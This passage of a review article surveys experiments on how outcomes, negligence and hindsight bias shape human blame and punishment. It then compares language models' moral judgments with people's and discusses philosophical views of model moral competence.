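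A second experiment, with 341 participants, showed how people combined negligence and outcome when they punished. Of those who read that Cynthia was negligent and killed the children, 83% wanted her jailed. When she killed them but could not have avoided the leaves, 18% did, and when she was negligent but hit only sticks, nobody did. Most people wanted her jailed only if she was negligent and the children died, much as the imaginary judge condemns Grace only if she means harm and harm results. Judgments of blame and wrongness depended mostly on whether Cynthia was negligent.

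These experiments do not isolate the effect of carelessness. The version with the swerving car removes Cynthia's negligence, but it also removes her choice to drive into the leaves, and people might have excused her just because she had no choice. Nobes and Martin also conclude that moral luck is mostly good luck, since careless drivers escape punishment when nobody is hurt, while those who kill get roughly what their carelessness deserves. The data don't settle this, because they show only that people punish the two drivers differently. Which driver gets the wrong punishment depends on how much punishment one thinks carelessness deserves when it does no harm.

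### Seeing both endings

In the leaf-pile experiments each person read only one ending, so nobody had to decide whether the lucky and the unlucky Cynthia deserve the same judgment. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) compared this design with one in which each person reads both endings. In the story, a mother is about to bath her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub and leaves the room for five minutes. In one ending the mother, Anna, returns to find her son drowned, while in the other, Beth finds hers standing where she left him.

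In one experiment, 196 people read about either Anna or Beth. In another, 95 people read about both and rated each. The table gives the effect of the outcome as Cohen's d, the difference between the two mothers' average ratings divided by a measure of how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Question about the mother | Outcome effect, separate groups | Outcome effect, same people | Same people who rated both mothers identically |
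|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How blameworthy is she? | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| How permissible was it? | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| How much punishment does she deserve? | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Neither effect on permissibility was statistically significant. A second story, about a toymaker who doesn't test his paint for lead, gave similar percentages when 320 people saw both endings: 89%, 83%, 90% and, for punishment, 55%.

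So most people who can compare the two mothers do not think that Anna is more to blame. The small effects that remain for wrongness and blame come from the minority who rated the mothers differently. The d of 0.24 reflects a difference in 13% of people's ratings, with everyone else rating the mothers alike, but the average could be the same if everyone blamed Anna slightly more.

Kneer and Machery conclude that when separate groups each read one story, the effects of outcome on judgments of wrongness and blame are mistakes, which people correct once they see what they are doing. They compare these mistakes to thinking a sentence is ungrammatical and then realizing it is fine. Some people may give equal ratings just to look consistent, since showing them both stories also shows them what the researchers are interested in. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same people had the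 same reason to look consistent about punishment, and over a third of them still punished Anna and Beth differently.

Kneer and Machery point out that people in everyday life and in court usually judge one case, after the harm has already happened. It would therefore also be wrong to treat the side-by-side answers as the true human pattern and the others as noise.

### How likely the harm seems afterwards

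Kneer and Machery also asked 566 people, each of whom read about only one of the mothers, what she knew and how likely an accident had been. The readers did not think that Anna knew or believed more about the danger than Beth did. But they put the chance of an accident at 59% on average when the boy drowned and at 47% when he didn't, and they agreed more strongly that Anna should have believed an accident was likely. Psychologists use the term hindsight bias for this tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened.

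Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, followed this up in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In their main story, Ms Russel houses her strawberry pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. In earlier years she paid for flood protection, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. The story has two endings: either the river stays low, or an unexpected downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

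Participants rated how likely the flood was objectively and whether Ms Russel had good reasons to believe that there would be none. Among those who read only one ending, people who read about a flood thought she had had less reason to feel safe, so they judged her more negligent and blamed her more. After controlling for her reasons and negligence, the outcome had no significant direct effect on blame. Punishment was instead related to the objective probability, and about two-thirds of the outcome's effect on punishment was direct.

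In the remaining experiments, Kneer and Skoczeń tried to shrink the outcome effect. They ran each experiment with the flood story and a second story. In the second, a man tests a repaired car by speeding through a crossing on a usually deserted road, and either meets nobody or injures another driver. The numbers are again Cohen's d.

| What the participants saw or did | Flood: blame | Flood: punishment | Car: blame | Car: punishment |
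|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| Read and rated both endings | 0.49 | 0.63 | under 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Estimated the risk before learning the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Read both possible endings, then learned which happened | 0.48 | 0.44 | not significant | 0.91 |
| Learned the risk from an expert | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

Asking people to estimate the risk in advance only slightly reduced the differences between readers of the two endings, and for the flood none of the reductions was statistically reliable. Giving readers an expert's estimate that the chance of a flood was 5% reduced the differences more. Readers of the two endings no longer differed significantly in how likely they thought the flood was or how negligent they thought Ms Russel was. They still differed somewhat in how much they blamed her, so the outcome probably has a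 small direct effect on blame, even though the mediation analysis had not detected one.

### Mistake, inference or excuse

People who see more danger after a flood may not be making a mistake. A flood is some evidence that floods were likely, so they might reasonably conclude that Ms Russel took a bigger risk than they would have thought after a dry year. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin suggest an explanation of this kind, in which people sensibly update their view of the agent when they learn the result.

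Kneer and Skoczeń argue that people make a mistake when they let the outcome change their estimate of the risk, partly because about 80% of those who saw both endings gave the two farmers the same risk, or nearly the same. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who is told about two identical farms, one flooded and one dry, should combine the two facts and give both farms the same risk, even if she thinks a flood is evidence of higher risk. The expert's figure is a better test, since people who have it can learn little more about the risk from the outcome. Over half of the participants still rated the objective probability above 5%, which looks more like an error than an inference, although some of them may not have believed the expert.

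The psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues propose instead that people blame the agent because the outcome was bad, then call the agent negligent to justify the blame. A mediation analysis cannot rule this out, because it does not show whether the judgment of blame or of negligence came first.

Nobes and Martin reply that readers cannot have made up Cynthia's carelessness as an excuse, because they wrote it into the story, and that it strongly affected every judgment. This shows that carelessness matters to people, but not that the extra negligence they see after a death is a reason for the extra blame rather than an excuse for it. The flood experiments are better evidence on that question. When the expert fixed the risk, the outcome effect on blame was about half as large as in the group without an expert, as one would expect if perceived risk contributes to blame. The drop was much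 smaller in the car story (from 0.52 to 0.40), so the excuse account may still explain part of the effect.

Alicke's evidence includes a story about a man who comes home, hears noises upstairs, sees a shadow move in his daughter's bedroom and shoots. Depending on the version, the man he kills is either a burglar with a criminal record or an innocent friend of the family. In 2023, Nobes and colleagues gave 300 people a similar story in which the innocent man was the daughter's boyfriend and, for some readers, the weapon was a baseball bat instead of a gun. Readers' punishment ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, were 2.0 points higher when the dead man was the boyfriend than when he was the burglar. Perceived negligence accounted for 1.66 points of this difference, and the direct effect was not significant.

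This seems to contradict the other studies, in which most of the effect on punishment was direct. The results probably differ because Garmess kills someone in both endings. In a second experiment, with 241 people, Nobes and colleagues compared an ending in which he kills the innocent man with one in which a burglar runs away unharmed, and the strong direct effect on punishment returned. So the size of an outcome effect also depends on how bad the better ending is.

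### What "blame" means, and who is asked

Cushman found that judgments of blame resemble judgments of punishment, while two later studies, by Kneer and Machery and by Nobes and Martin, found that they are closer to judgments of wrongness. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Cushman asked how much blame the agent deserves, and the later studies asked how blameworthy she is. Kneer and Machery mention unpublished findings from several researchers that answers about "blame" depend more on outcomes than answers about being "blameworthy". If that holds up, the two sets of results do not conflict, and the idea that people judge harm through two processes is still tenable. The first process would have to cover what agents should have believed as well as what they did believe, as Nobes and Martin propose.

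Nearly all of these participants were American or British, and many came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared ten societies, including small-scale ones, and found wide variation in how much intentions and outcomes affect moral judgments. In their story of accidental injury, a man trips at a crowded party and his hand hits a seated stranger in the face, badly bruising his eye. McNamara and colleagues (2019) found that Yasawan people in Fiji judged accidents more severely than failed attempts to harm, the opposite of the usual Western result.

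Yasawans appear to care more about outcomes, but Nobes and colleagues think it more likely that they care about intentions and are especially strict about carelessness, and so blame the man for not looking where he was going. This is only a plausible guess for now, because neither study of these societies measured negligence. But it means that societies might differ in how much care people expect of each other rather than in how much weight they give to intentions.

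Judgments also differ between countries that researchers often treat as one population. In Canada, an earlier team found that the dead man's identity affected how much people blamed Garmess only when Garmess used a gun. In the United States it mattered with either weapon, and in the mostly British sample it mattered more with a bat. Nobes and colleagues suspect that this is because people in these countries see the weapons differently. The United States has over 100 guns per hundred people and Britain has about five. Few people in Britain play baseball, so a bat by the bed looks like a weapon there. Other details of the studies differed too, so the explanation is uncertain, but readers in different places can infer different amounts of carelessness from the same story.

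### What a fair comparison with people has to fix

Whether a model appears to weigh outcomes as people do can depend on which people's answers it is compared with. If a model rates Anna and Beth as equally blameworthy, it agrees with 87% of the people who read about both mothers, but it does not show the outcome effect that appeared when separate groups read about one mother each.

Researchers should therefore compare a model that gets each story in a fresh prompt with people who read only one ending. If both stories are in the same prompt, or the model's earlier answers are still in its context, they should compare it with people who rated both.

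The wording of the question also has to match, including whether it uses "blame" or "blameworthy". Averaging the answers to different questions into one moral score would mix judgments that outcomes affect little with one that they affect a lot.

The information about care is easier to overlook. If a model and a group of people rate Grace differently for the accident, they may weigh outcomes differently, or they may only differ about how careful she was. A researcher can reduce this ambiguity by stating in the story what precautions she took, and can check for it by asking both the people and the model how negligent she was and how likely the harm seemed.

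Finally, researchers need to name the population that supplies the human ratings and have a reason for choosing it. A model's agreement with American volunteers on a paid website is evidence only about that group, and the Yasawan results are a reason not to treat it as agreement with people in general.

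## What language models have answered

As of October 2026, no published study seems to give a current language model all four versions of a story like Grace's and report its rating of each. The size of the intention and outcome effects in today's models is therefore unknown, and so is whether they judge accidents more or less harshly than failed attempts. One study varies only the outcome, for an agent who means no harm, and others vary only what the agent knew or was trying to do, while the harm stays the same. Their results can't be combined to fill in the missing ratings, because the studies use different stories, questions and models.

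*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) provides comparable human data from an experiment that varied both what an agent knew and whether harm resulted. People's ratings of wrongness depended almost entirely on what the agent knew. They also blamed a human agent more after a bad outcome, but only if the agent had not known. When the agent was a robot, they blamed it less after a bad outcome. The results for human agents fit Cushman's two-process account and could serve as a comparison for a future test of models.

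### One decision, two endings

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) is the closest study to a direct test. It took eight experiments that had been run on people and repeated them with four chat models: GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat. Two of the eight used the story of Ms Russel, the farmer who spends her flood-protection money on her workers' kitchens. She never means any harm, so these two experiments cover the neutral act and the accident but not the failed attempt or intentional harm.

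In the first experiment, each model first estimated the risk of a flood. The researchers put that estimate back into the prompt, added one of the two endings and asked six questions. These covered how likely the flood had been, whether Ms Russel had good reason to expect no flood, how reckless and how negligent she was, how much she was to blame and how much punishment she deserved. They collected 100 answers from each model, but could use only 99 from GPT-4, 77 from Claude 2.1, 54 from Llama 2 and 28 from Gemini Pro.

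GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 judged Ms Russel more harshly on all six questions when the flood came. Kneer and Skoczeń had found that people's judgments differed reliably on five of the six, all except recklessness. The outcome also had a much larger effect on the models. Cohen's d ranged from 1.43 to 5.97 in these three models, while the largest among people was 0.83, for punishment.

Part of this gap arises because the models' answers varied less than people's (an average standard deviation of 0.88, against 1.62), and d is larger when answers vary less. If people's answers had varied as little, the same difference in points would have given a d of about 1.5 instead of 0.83. That is close to the smallest of the models' effects but far below the largest, so at least some models probably did react more strongly to the flood than people did. The calculation is rough because 0.88 is an average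 over all the models and questions, and answers to some questions may have varied much less.

Llama 2's results need extra caution. It first estimated the risk before reading the ending, when the text was the same for both groups, yet its estimates already differed between them (d = 0.60). The difference could be due to chance, or to discarding unusable answers if the ending affected which answers were usable.

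In the second experiment, the models read and rated both endings, like the people who compared Anna and Beth. GPT-4's answers about risk, recklessness and negligence no longer differed reliably between the endings, and it put the chance of a flood at 50% for both in all 99 usable trials. It still assigned more blame and punishment after the flood, as people do. Claude 2.1's answers changed in a less human way. The table gives Claude 2.1's outcome effects as Cohen's d.

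| Question to Claude 2.1 | One ending per prompt | Both endings in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Did she have good reason to expect no flood? | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| How reckless was she? | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| How negligent was she? | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| How much is she to blame? | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| How much punishment does she deserve? | 2.86 | 5.62 |

Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro all exaggerated the human pattern when they read one ending, but their results had little in common when they read both. Claude 2.1 then judged the two farmers more alike in carelessness but further apart in blame, whereas in people the effect on blame shrinks too. Llama 2 differed from people even more, because its effects grew on every question except the one about the farmer's reasons. Gemini Pro showed no reliable differences on most questions, but it gave only 27 usable answers, which is too few to conclude much.

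People who estimate the risk first show a larger outcome effect on punishment than on blame. Claude 2.1 showed the reverse in both experiments, although this too could come from differences in how much its answers varied. None of the six questions was about whether Ms Russel's decision was wrong, so the study can't show whether these models separate wrongness from blame. None of the other partial tests covers both either.

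### A patient who did not know the risk

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* keeps the outcome fixed and varies what a person knew, and it is the only one of these partial tests to cover a broad set of recent models. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 4 Scout, and ran seven of them both with and without written reasoning, for 19 configurations in total. They took their main stories and the human ratings from earlier research on kidney transplants. In these stories, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no unhealthy habits, while Patient B has, for example, smoked or drunk heavily.

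In the first set of stories, B either gave up the habit after the diagnosis or carried on. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's average rating of B's responsibility for the habit was 4.42, and the models' average was 4.43. Both averages are near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for disagreement, so the close match is only weak evidence that models and people judge alike. Models that reasoned first also gave ratings close to people's for B's responsibility for the disease and for being denied the kidney, while models that answered directly gave lower ratings on both. Stopping the habit affected people's and models' ratings similarly. Both held B less responsible for the disease and for being denied the kidney, but hardly less responsible for the habit itself.

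The second set of stories varied B's knowledge. In one version, B knew that the habit could cause kidney failure. In another, B did not know but could easily have found out, and most people in the community were aware of the risk. In the third, B had no easy way of finding out, and most of the community didn't either. People gave nearly the same ratings in all three cases. The models rated a patient who could easily have found out as about as responsible as one who knew, but rated a patient with no easy way of finding out as much less responsible. For nearly every model configuration, ratings on every question varied more with B's knowledge than people's did.

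In effect, the models treated avoidable ignorance like knowledge and excused only ignorance that B could not have avoided. This is close to how a negligence standard works. They also excused patients who had been falsely reassured about the risk roughly as much as patients who had no information, and it made almost no difference whether the reassurance came from a person or an AI system.

The human ratings are more surprising than the models' ratings. The researchers suggest that people often rely on intuition instead of reasoning about what someone knew, and they cite Cushman's 2008 experiments. But Kupfer and colleagues note that people in those experiments judged wrongness mainly by the agent's state of mind, which makes the experiments odd support for the claim. A simpler explanation may be that people did not believe the story. Most adults have heard that smoking and heavy drinking are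 bad for you and may find it hard to imagine a community where nobody could know this, while a model may accept the premise as stated. Many people in the flood experiments seem to have disregarded the expert's estimate in the same way.

The study shows that what a person knew can strongly affect the judgments of recent models, at least when the harm is to the person's own health. It can't measure the effect of outcome or intention, because it includes no patient who drinks heavily and stays well, and nobody who intends any harm. It also has no case like a failed attempt.

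### From responsibility to consequences

The same researchers asked who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B, and the rest preferred to decide at random. Models that reasoned first chose A 9.4% of the time, and models that answered directly chose A 24.7% of the time. Most configurations chose the random option in nearly every trial. The models also rated deciding on the basis of B's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7). Two exceptions were Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose A, and GPT-5.4-mini, whose choices were closest to people's but which gave the kidney to B about 20% of the time.

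Turning reasoning on widened the gap. It raised responsibility ratings in five of the seven models, by more than 0.7 points on average in Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash. But if anything, it made random allocation more common. When a model rated B highly responsible but chose at random, it usually acknowledged B's responsibility in its written reasoning and set it aside in favor of fairness or equal treatment.

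This doesn't necessarily show a gap between blame and punishment, even though B would lose the kidney because of past behaviour. The models were choosing between two sick people, and treating both equally is a common principle in medicine. A model that doesn't count drinking against a patient might still recommend prison for Cynthia. The models were also less likely to call B "at fault" for not getting the kidney than to call B "responsible", while people showed no comparable difference. The choice of word is therefore likely to affect comparisons of models with people on blame, and it may not affect both in the same way.

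The preference for random choice could come from training on human feedback, which discourages answers that look discriminatory. The researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the models call allocation by behaviour unfair instead of just avoiding it, and because the gap grows with reasoning. The first reason is weak, since a model that has learned to avoid discrimination could easily have learned to call it unfair too.

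Models can also be more lenient in their actions than in their judgments. In *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, GPT-5 consistently condemned morally questionable acts but often helped when a user directly asked it to make one possible. It always refused in a control scenario where the user's malicious intent was explicit. Intent apparently affected whether GPT-5 helped, but this comparison does not weigh the effect of intention against that of outcome, and the control scenario may have differed in other ways.

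### What models count as careless

People blame someone more after a bad outcome largely because they suspect carelessness, so it would help to know what makes a model call someone careless. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeats an experiment that compared two standards for negligence. Under the economic standard, known to lawyers as the Hand Formula, people are negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The social standard compares their conduct with what other people normally do. Both models' and people's judgments of negligence depended much more on what others do than on costs and benefits.

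This suggests that, in the powder story, "most visitors check the label" would make Grace seem more negligent than "checking the label takes a second" would. A researcher who wants to rule out carelessness should probably state that she did what people normally do. The experiment concerns negligence alone, so it does not show how much more careless a model judges someone to be after a bad outcome. The flood experiments are better evidence on that, since three of the four models judged Ms Russel more negligent when the flood came.

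### Side effects and means

Other tests vary how an agent's intention relates to a harm that happens in every version, or that the agent at least knows will happen. In the simplest, Almeida and colleagues' version of Joshua Knobe's experiment, a company chairman hears that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits, and the programme goes ahead. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and he again says he doesn't care about the environment.

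Among people, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 23% said he helped it intentionally. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always answered yes in the harmful version and no in the helpful one. Almeida and colleagues found a smaller difference between the two versions in Llama 2.

The chairman knows about the side effect in advance, so the harm is not accidental. His case is still relevant to the four-story test, because a model that readily treats harm as intended may attribute a bad intention to an agent who causes harm by accident if the story is vague about what the agent believed.

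*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* used a larger set of stories, with 50 generated scenarios in eight versions each. In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, which will close it to the neighbourhood for a while. The closure is either a means to the improvements or a side effect of them, and it is either avoidable or bound to happen anyway because of a city order. The versions also vary whether the agent acts or fails to stop someone else. The researchers tested people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on ten of the scenarios.

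Like people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated acts as less permissible and harms as more intended when the harm was avoidable and when it was a means to an end. In people, avoidability affected permissibility ratings more than being a means did (0.24 against 0.09), and the researchers describe the effects as rather weak. Permissibility and intention ratings were less closely related in the models than in people. One reason may be that the models' intention ratings varied little, because the models often avoided the question with a neutral answer or chose the lowest possible rating.

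GPT-4 had also written the details of the stories from the researchers' templates, so it was judging its own prose. Its answers might be less consistent on stories from another source. Because Noor's neighbours lose their park whether or not she intends it, the stories can't show how a model judges an agent who intends harm and fails.

An earlier study did not find the difference between means and side effects. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, collected stories from 24 research papers and asked 25 people to answer yes or no to each. Most of the stories ask who or what caused an event. Only 62, from four of the papers, ask whether an act was morally permissible, and these are mostly dilemmas in which the agent can save some people by harming others. The researchers labelled each one with up to five factors:

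- whether the harm is a means or a side effect;
- whether it is avoidable;
- whether the agent uses personal force, such as a push;
- whether the agent benefits or only other people do;
- whether the agent intervenes on the source of the danger or on its potential victims.

A factor's influence was the average share of yes answers to stories with one feature minus the average share for stories with the opposite feature. People were more willing to permit harm as a side effect than as a means, but no model showed a clear preference. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 resembled people in how personal force affected their answers. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude gave inevitability far more weight than the other models did. People were more likely to permit acts that also saved the agent, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned towards acts that saved only others.

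The two studies may disagree about GPT-4 because they compared stories differently. Only one detail changes between versions of the story about Noor's park. The subtraction in *MoCa* compares different stories, and with only 62 in total, the stories about means could differ from those about side effects in many other ways. The stakes also differ, since a closed park is a much smaller harm than a death. The controlled comparison deserves more weight on this point, although it covers only ten scenarios.

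None of *MoCa*'s five moral factors contrasts what an agent believed with what happened. The dataset includes whether an agent was aware of the relevant facts, but only in the stories about causes. *MoCa* is therefore useful here mainly for its method, which shows that a model can agree more with people overall while still weighting some factors quite differently from them.

Nie and colleagues also checked whether models sometimes disagreed with people because they had misread a moral story. They asked each model to explain its answers to stories on which it had disagreed, and looked for explanations that changed the facts. They found none in ten from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, two in ten from Claude and three in ten from a smaller GPT-3 model. A four-story test would need the same check, to catch answers based on a misreading of Grace's false belief. This was a concern with older models such as Google's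 LaMDA, which performed at about chance across a set of theory-of-mind tasks in *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023).

### Why measures of agreement can conflict

Reports that a model agrees with people can rest on different calculations. A correlation shows whether the model gives higher ratings to the stories that people rate higher. Comparing averages shows whether the model is harsher or more lenient than people overall. Neither shows how much the model's ratings change when the agent's intention or the outcome changes. Measuring that requires calculating the effect of intention and the effect of outcome separately for people and for the model.

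Suppose people and two models rate how wrong the act is in each of ten stories, on a scale from 1 to 7. Four stories describe neutral acts, one describes an accident, one a failed attempt and four intentional harms. All the numbers are invented.

| | People | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral acts (four stories) | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Accident (one story) | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Failed attempt (one story) | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
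| Intentional harms (four stories) | 7 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Average over the ten stories | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation with people | | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Intention effect | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Outcome effect | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Model 1's ratings have a correlation of 0.95 with people's and the same average. But the model judges the accident more harshly than the attempt, and it gives intention half the weight that people do and outcome twice the weight. The correlation is still high because eight of the ten stories are easy and the model gets them all right. With one story of each kind, the correlation would be 0.80, and adding more neutral acts and intentional harms would push it toward 1.

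Model 2's ratings correlate perfectly with people's, but they stay near the middle of the scale, so both effects are half the size of people's. If the model instead rated every story one point higher than people do, the correlation would still be perfect and both effects would match, but the averages would differ.

In the real studies, too, the models' average answers correlated strongly with people's even though outcomes affected the two differently. When each model read one ending of the flood story, the correlation was 0.84 for GPT-4, 0.75 for Claude 2.1 and 0.71 for Llama 2, but the models' outcome effects were much larger than people's. When the models read both endings, the correlations were higher, from 0.82 to 0.96, but Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 showed larger outcome effects on blame while people showed smaller ones.

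Those last correlations may also be high for a trivial reason. People's answers in that experiment had an average standard deviation of 9.99, which is impossible on a seven-point scale, so that average must include some answers given on a scale up to 100. If the correlations used the same unadjusted numbers, they would mostly reflect that people and models both give larger numbers for a percentage than for a seven-point rating. A model could then get the moral questions badly wrong and still have a correlation close to 1.

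Correlations also vary a lot between topics. GPT-4's was 0.96 for judgments of deception but 0.58, and not statistically reliable, for judgments of whether someone had validly consented. A high correlation for moral judgment in general would therefore be weak evidence about accidents and attempts, especially if few of the stories involve them.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* reports that people and models gave almost identical average ratings of B's responsibility for the habit but differed widely on who should get the kidney and on whether B's ignorance was an excuse. The similar averages are also weak evidence of agreement because the models' average of 4.43 combines 19 configurations, and harsh models could offset lenient ones.

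Nie and colleagues classed the answers to each story as yes, no or ambiguous, where "ambiguous" meant that people were split roughly evenly. They counted how often a model's answer fell into the same category as people's. GPT-4 scored highest on the moral stories, at 41.9%. But people's answers were ambiguous for 29 of the 62 stories, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47%.

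They also searched for a prompt that would bring an older GPT-3.5 model closer to people. The best prompt for the moral stories was "James is a consequentialist", which raised agreement with people from 32.3% to 40.4%. But the same prompt lowered the model's score on a second measure, which used only the 33 stories on which people clearly leaned one way. This measure gives the chance that the model is more inclined to say yes to a story that people permit than to one that they forbid, so guessing scores 0.5. The model's score fell from 0.67 to 0.46, which is no better than guessing. Most likely, the prompt moved more of the model's answers towards the middle, where they matched the many ambiguous stories but no longer separated acts that people accept from acts that they condemn. The second measure is imprecise, however, because it used so few stories.

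## Three views of what agreement with people shows

Suppose a researcher runs the missing test, giving a current model all four versions of Grace's story and of a hundred others like it. The model condemns the failed attempts and excuses most of the accidents, and intention and outcome affect its judgments about as much as they affect people's. Researchers would still disagree about what the results showed.

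The ability view is that the model has a working grasp of why intention matters, whether or not it has any experiences. The imitation view is that it could have given the same answers by reproducing the way people write about right and wrong. The competence view is that matching people's verdicts is the wrong test, even if the model passes it on every new story, because a good moral judge also has to find the relevant facts, weigh them and decide for the right reasons.

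Few writers on any side discuss accidents and attempts specifically. Most argue about moral judgment or minds in general, so applying their arguments to Grace takes an extra step.

### The ability view

On the ability view, understanding why intention matters means being able to judge cases accordingly. Someone with this ability will judge Grace differently if her belief about the powder changes, but not if only the colour of the cup does. If a model does this across many varied and unfamiliar stories, memory can't explain its success, so it must have the ability. It doesn't need to feel anything about the friend's death to understand why intention matters.

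Two ideas from the philosophy of mind support this. Functionalists such as Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a computer could in principle have beliefs. Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and intentions to the extent that this helps them explain and predict its behaviour. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) applies Dennett's idea to language models. Suppose people assume that a model has understood that Grace thinks the powder is sugar, and this lets them reliably predict that it will excuse her, call the death an accident and advise against prosecuting her. On Dennett's account, they would be justified in describing the model that way.

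A model could have learned all this from text. People often write about what others meant to do. They apologise by saying something was an accident, accuse each other of doing things on purpose, and argue in court about what a defendant knew. In such writing, what a person believed helps to predict the next words, so training a model to predict text rewards it for keeping track of beliefs. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that many researchers once thought they would have to program moral theory into a machine or have it learn values from people's choices. Training on internet text, followed by instruction tuning and human feedback, turned out to be enough for at least some kinds of moral reasoning.

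Zhu and Lazar also present new evidence that models can identify more of the relevant moral points than earlier tests suggested. They reuse MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis should cover. In the original test, models wrote free answers, and even the best model missed a good share of those points. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write these lists themselves. An automated judge then checked how many of the philosophers' points each model's list contained. The table gives weighted scores for five of the seven models on the same 100 dilemmas.

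| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's list | Philosophers' points in its free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

A model that leaves a consideration out of its answer may still have learned that it matters. But the small models did almost as well as the large ones, and Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either the small models have learned nearly as much ethics as the best ones, or fairly generic points are enough to do well on the task. Breadth may have helped too, because a list that covers more ground is more likely to include any particular point. Zhu and Lazar compared the lists of 11 large models with the philosophers' lists on 100 dilemmas, which they chose because the philosophers' lists seemed to have the most unique points.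 They counted 5,748 points that only a model had listed and 2,542 that only a philosopher had.

Zhu and Lazar treat writing a list as evidence of knowledge, and organising a sound argument as a further ability. The difference matters in Grace's case because a model may list "what did she believe about the powder?" as a relevant question and still give the same verdict whatever she believed.

The main objection to the ability view is that a test result can show less about a model than about a person. Someone who excuses Grace will probably also excuse a colleague who deletes a file by mistake, because these judgments tend to go together in people, but we cannot assume that they do in models. Street sees some benefit in ascribing mental states to models but warns that doing so may lead people to expect the wrong behaviour, because models are built and process information so differently from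 humans. The ability view is compatible with this objection because it requires success on varied and unfamiliar stories, but the existing tests of intention and outcome do not provide evidence of such success.

### The imitation view

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) describes the "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate reasoning without genuine understanding. Psychologists have published stories like Grace's, along with people's ratings, since at least 2007. A model trained on some of these, and on many ordinary excuses and accusations, might have learned only that phrases such as "she thought it was sugar" go with lenient verdicts. It would do well on familiar stories, but this would not show how it would judge a story that lacked those phrases or used them misleadingly.

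Most existing evaluations would not rule this out. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 66 used fixed test cases, and newer models may have seen the widely available ones during training.

There is also some evidence that models learn moral patterns piecemeal. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from Lazar's MINT Lab, describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that used two questionnaires, one on abstract values and one on judgments of concrete cases. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered each questionnaire about as consistently as people do. But their abstract values accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgments of cases, compared with 17% to 38% in people. A judge who held a value would presumably apply it. The link is loose in people too, though,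 and both models are now old.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a more ambitious argument, which does not depend on how well models do in tests. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
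3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither the thoughts nor the sense of ownership, so they lack free will in that sense.
5. People should therefore not hold language models morally responsible.

To explain the second premise, Keshet contrasts a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that shows 22°C. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken, but if the temperature is really 15°C, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading has meaning only for the people who look at it.

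Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Keshet argues that training teaches a model which words tend to follow which, and that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things the words refer to. He says that drawing a word at random from a set of probabilities is not choosing it, and that reasoning models only produce more text in the same way before they answer. His example is a model that says in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another justifies breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. The same model might excuse Grace in response to one prompt and argue fluently for her guilt in response to the next.

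Keshet also answers the philosophers the ability view relies on. He replies to Dennett's followers that treating a system as if it had beliefs is a way of predicting it, and does not make the beliefs meaningful to the system. He tells functionalists that giving the same outputs for the same inputs does not show that the system's states mean anything to it or that it stands by its answers.

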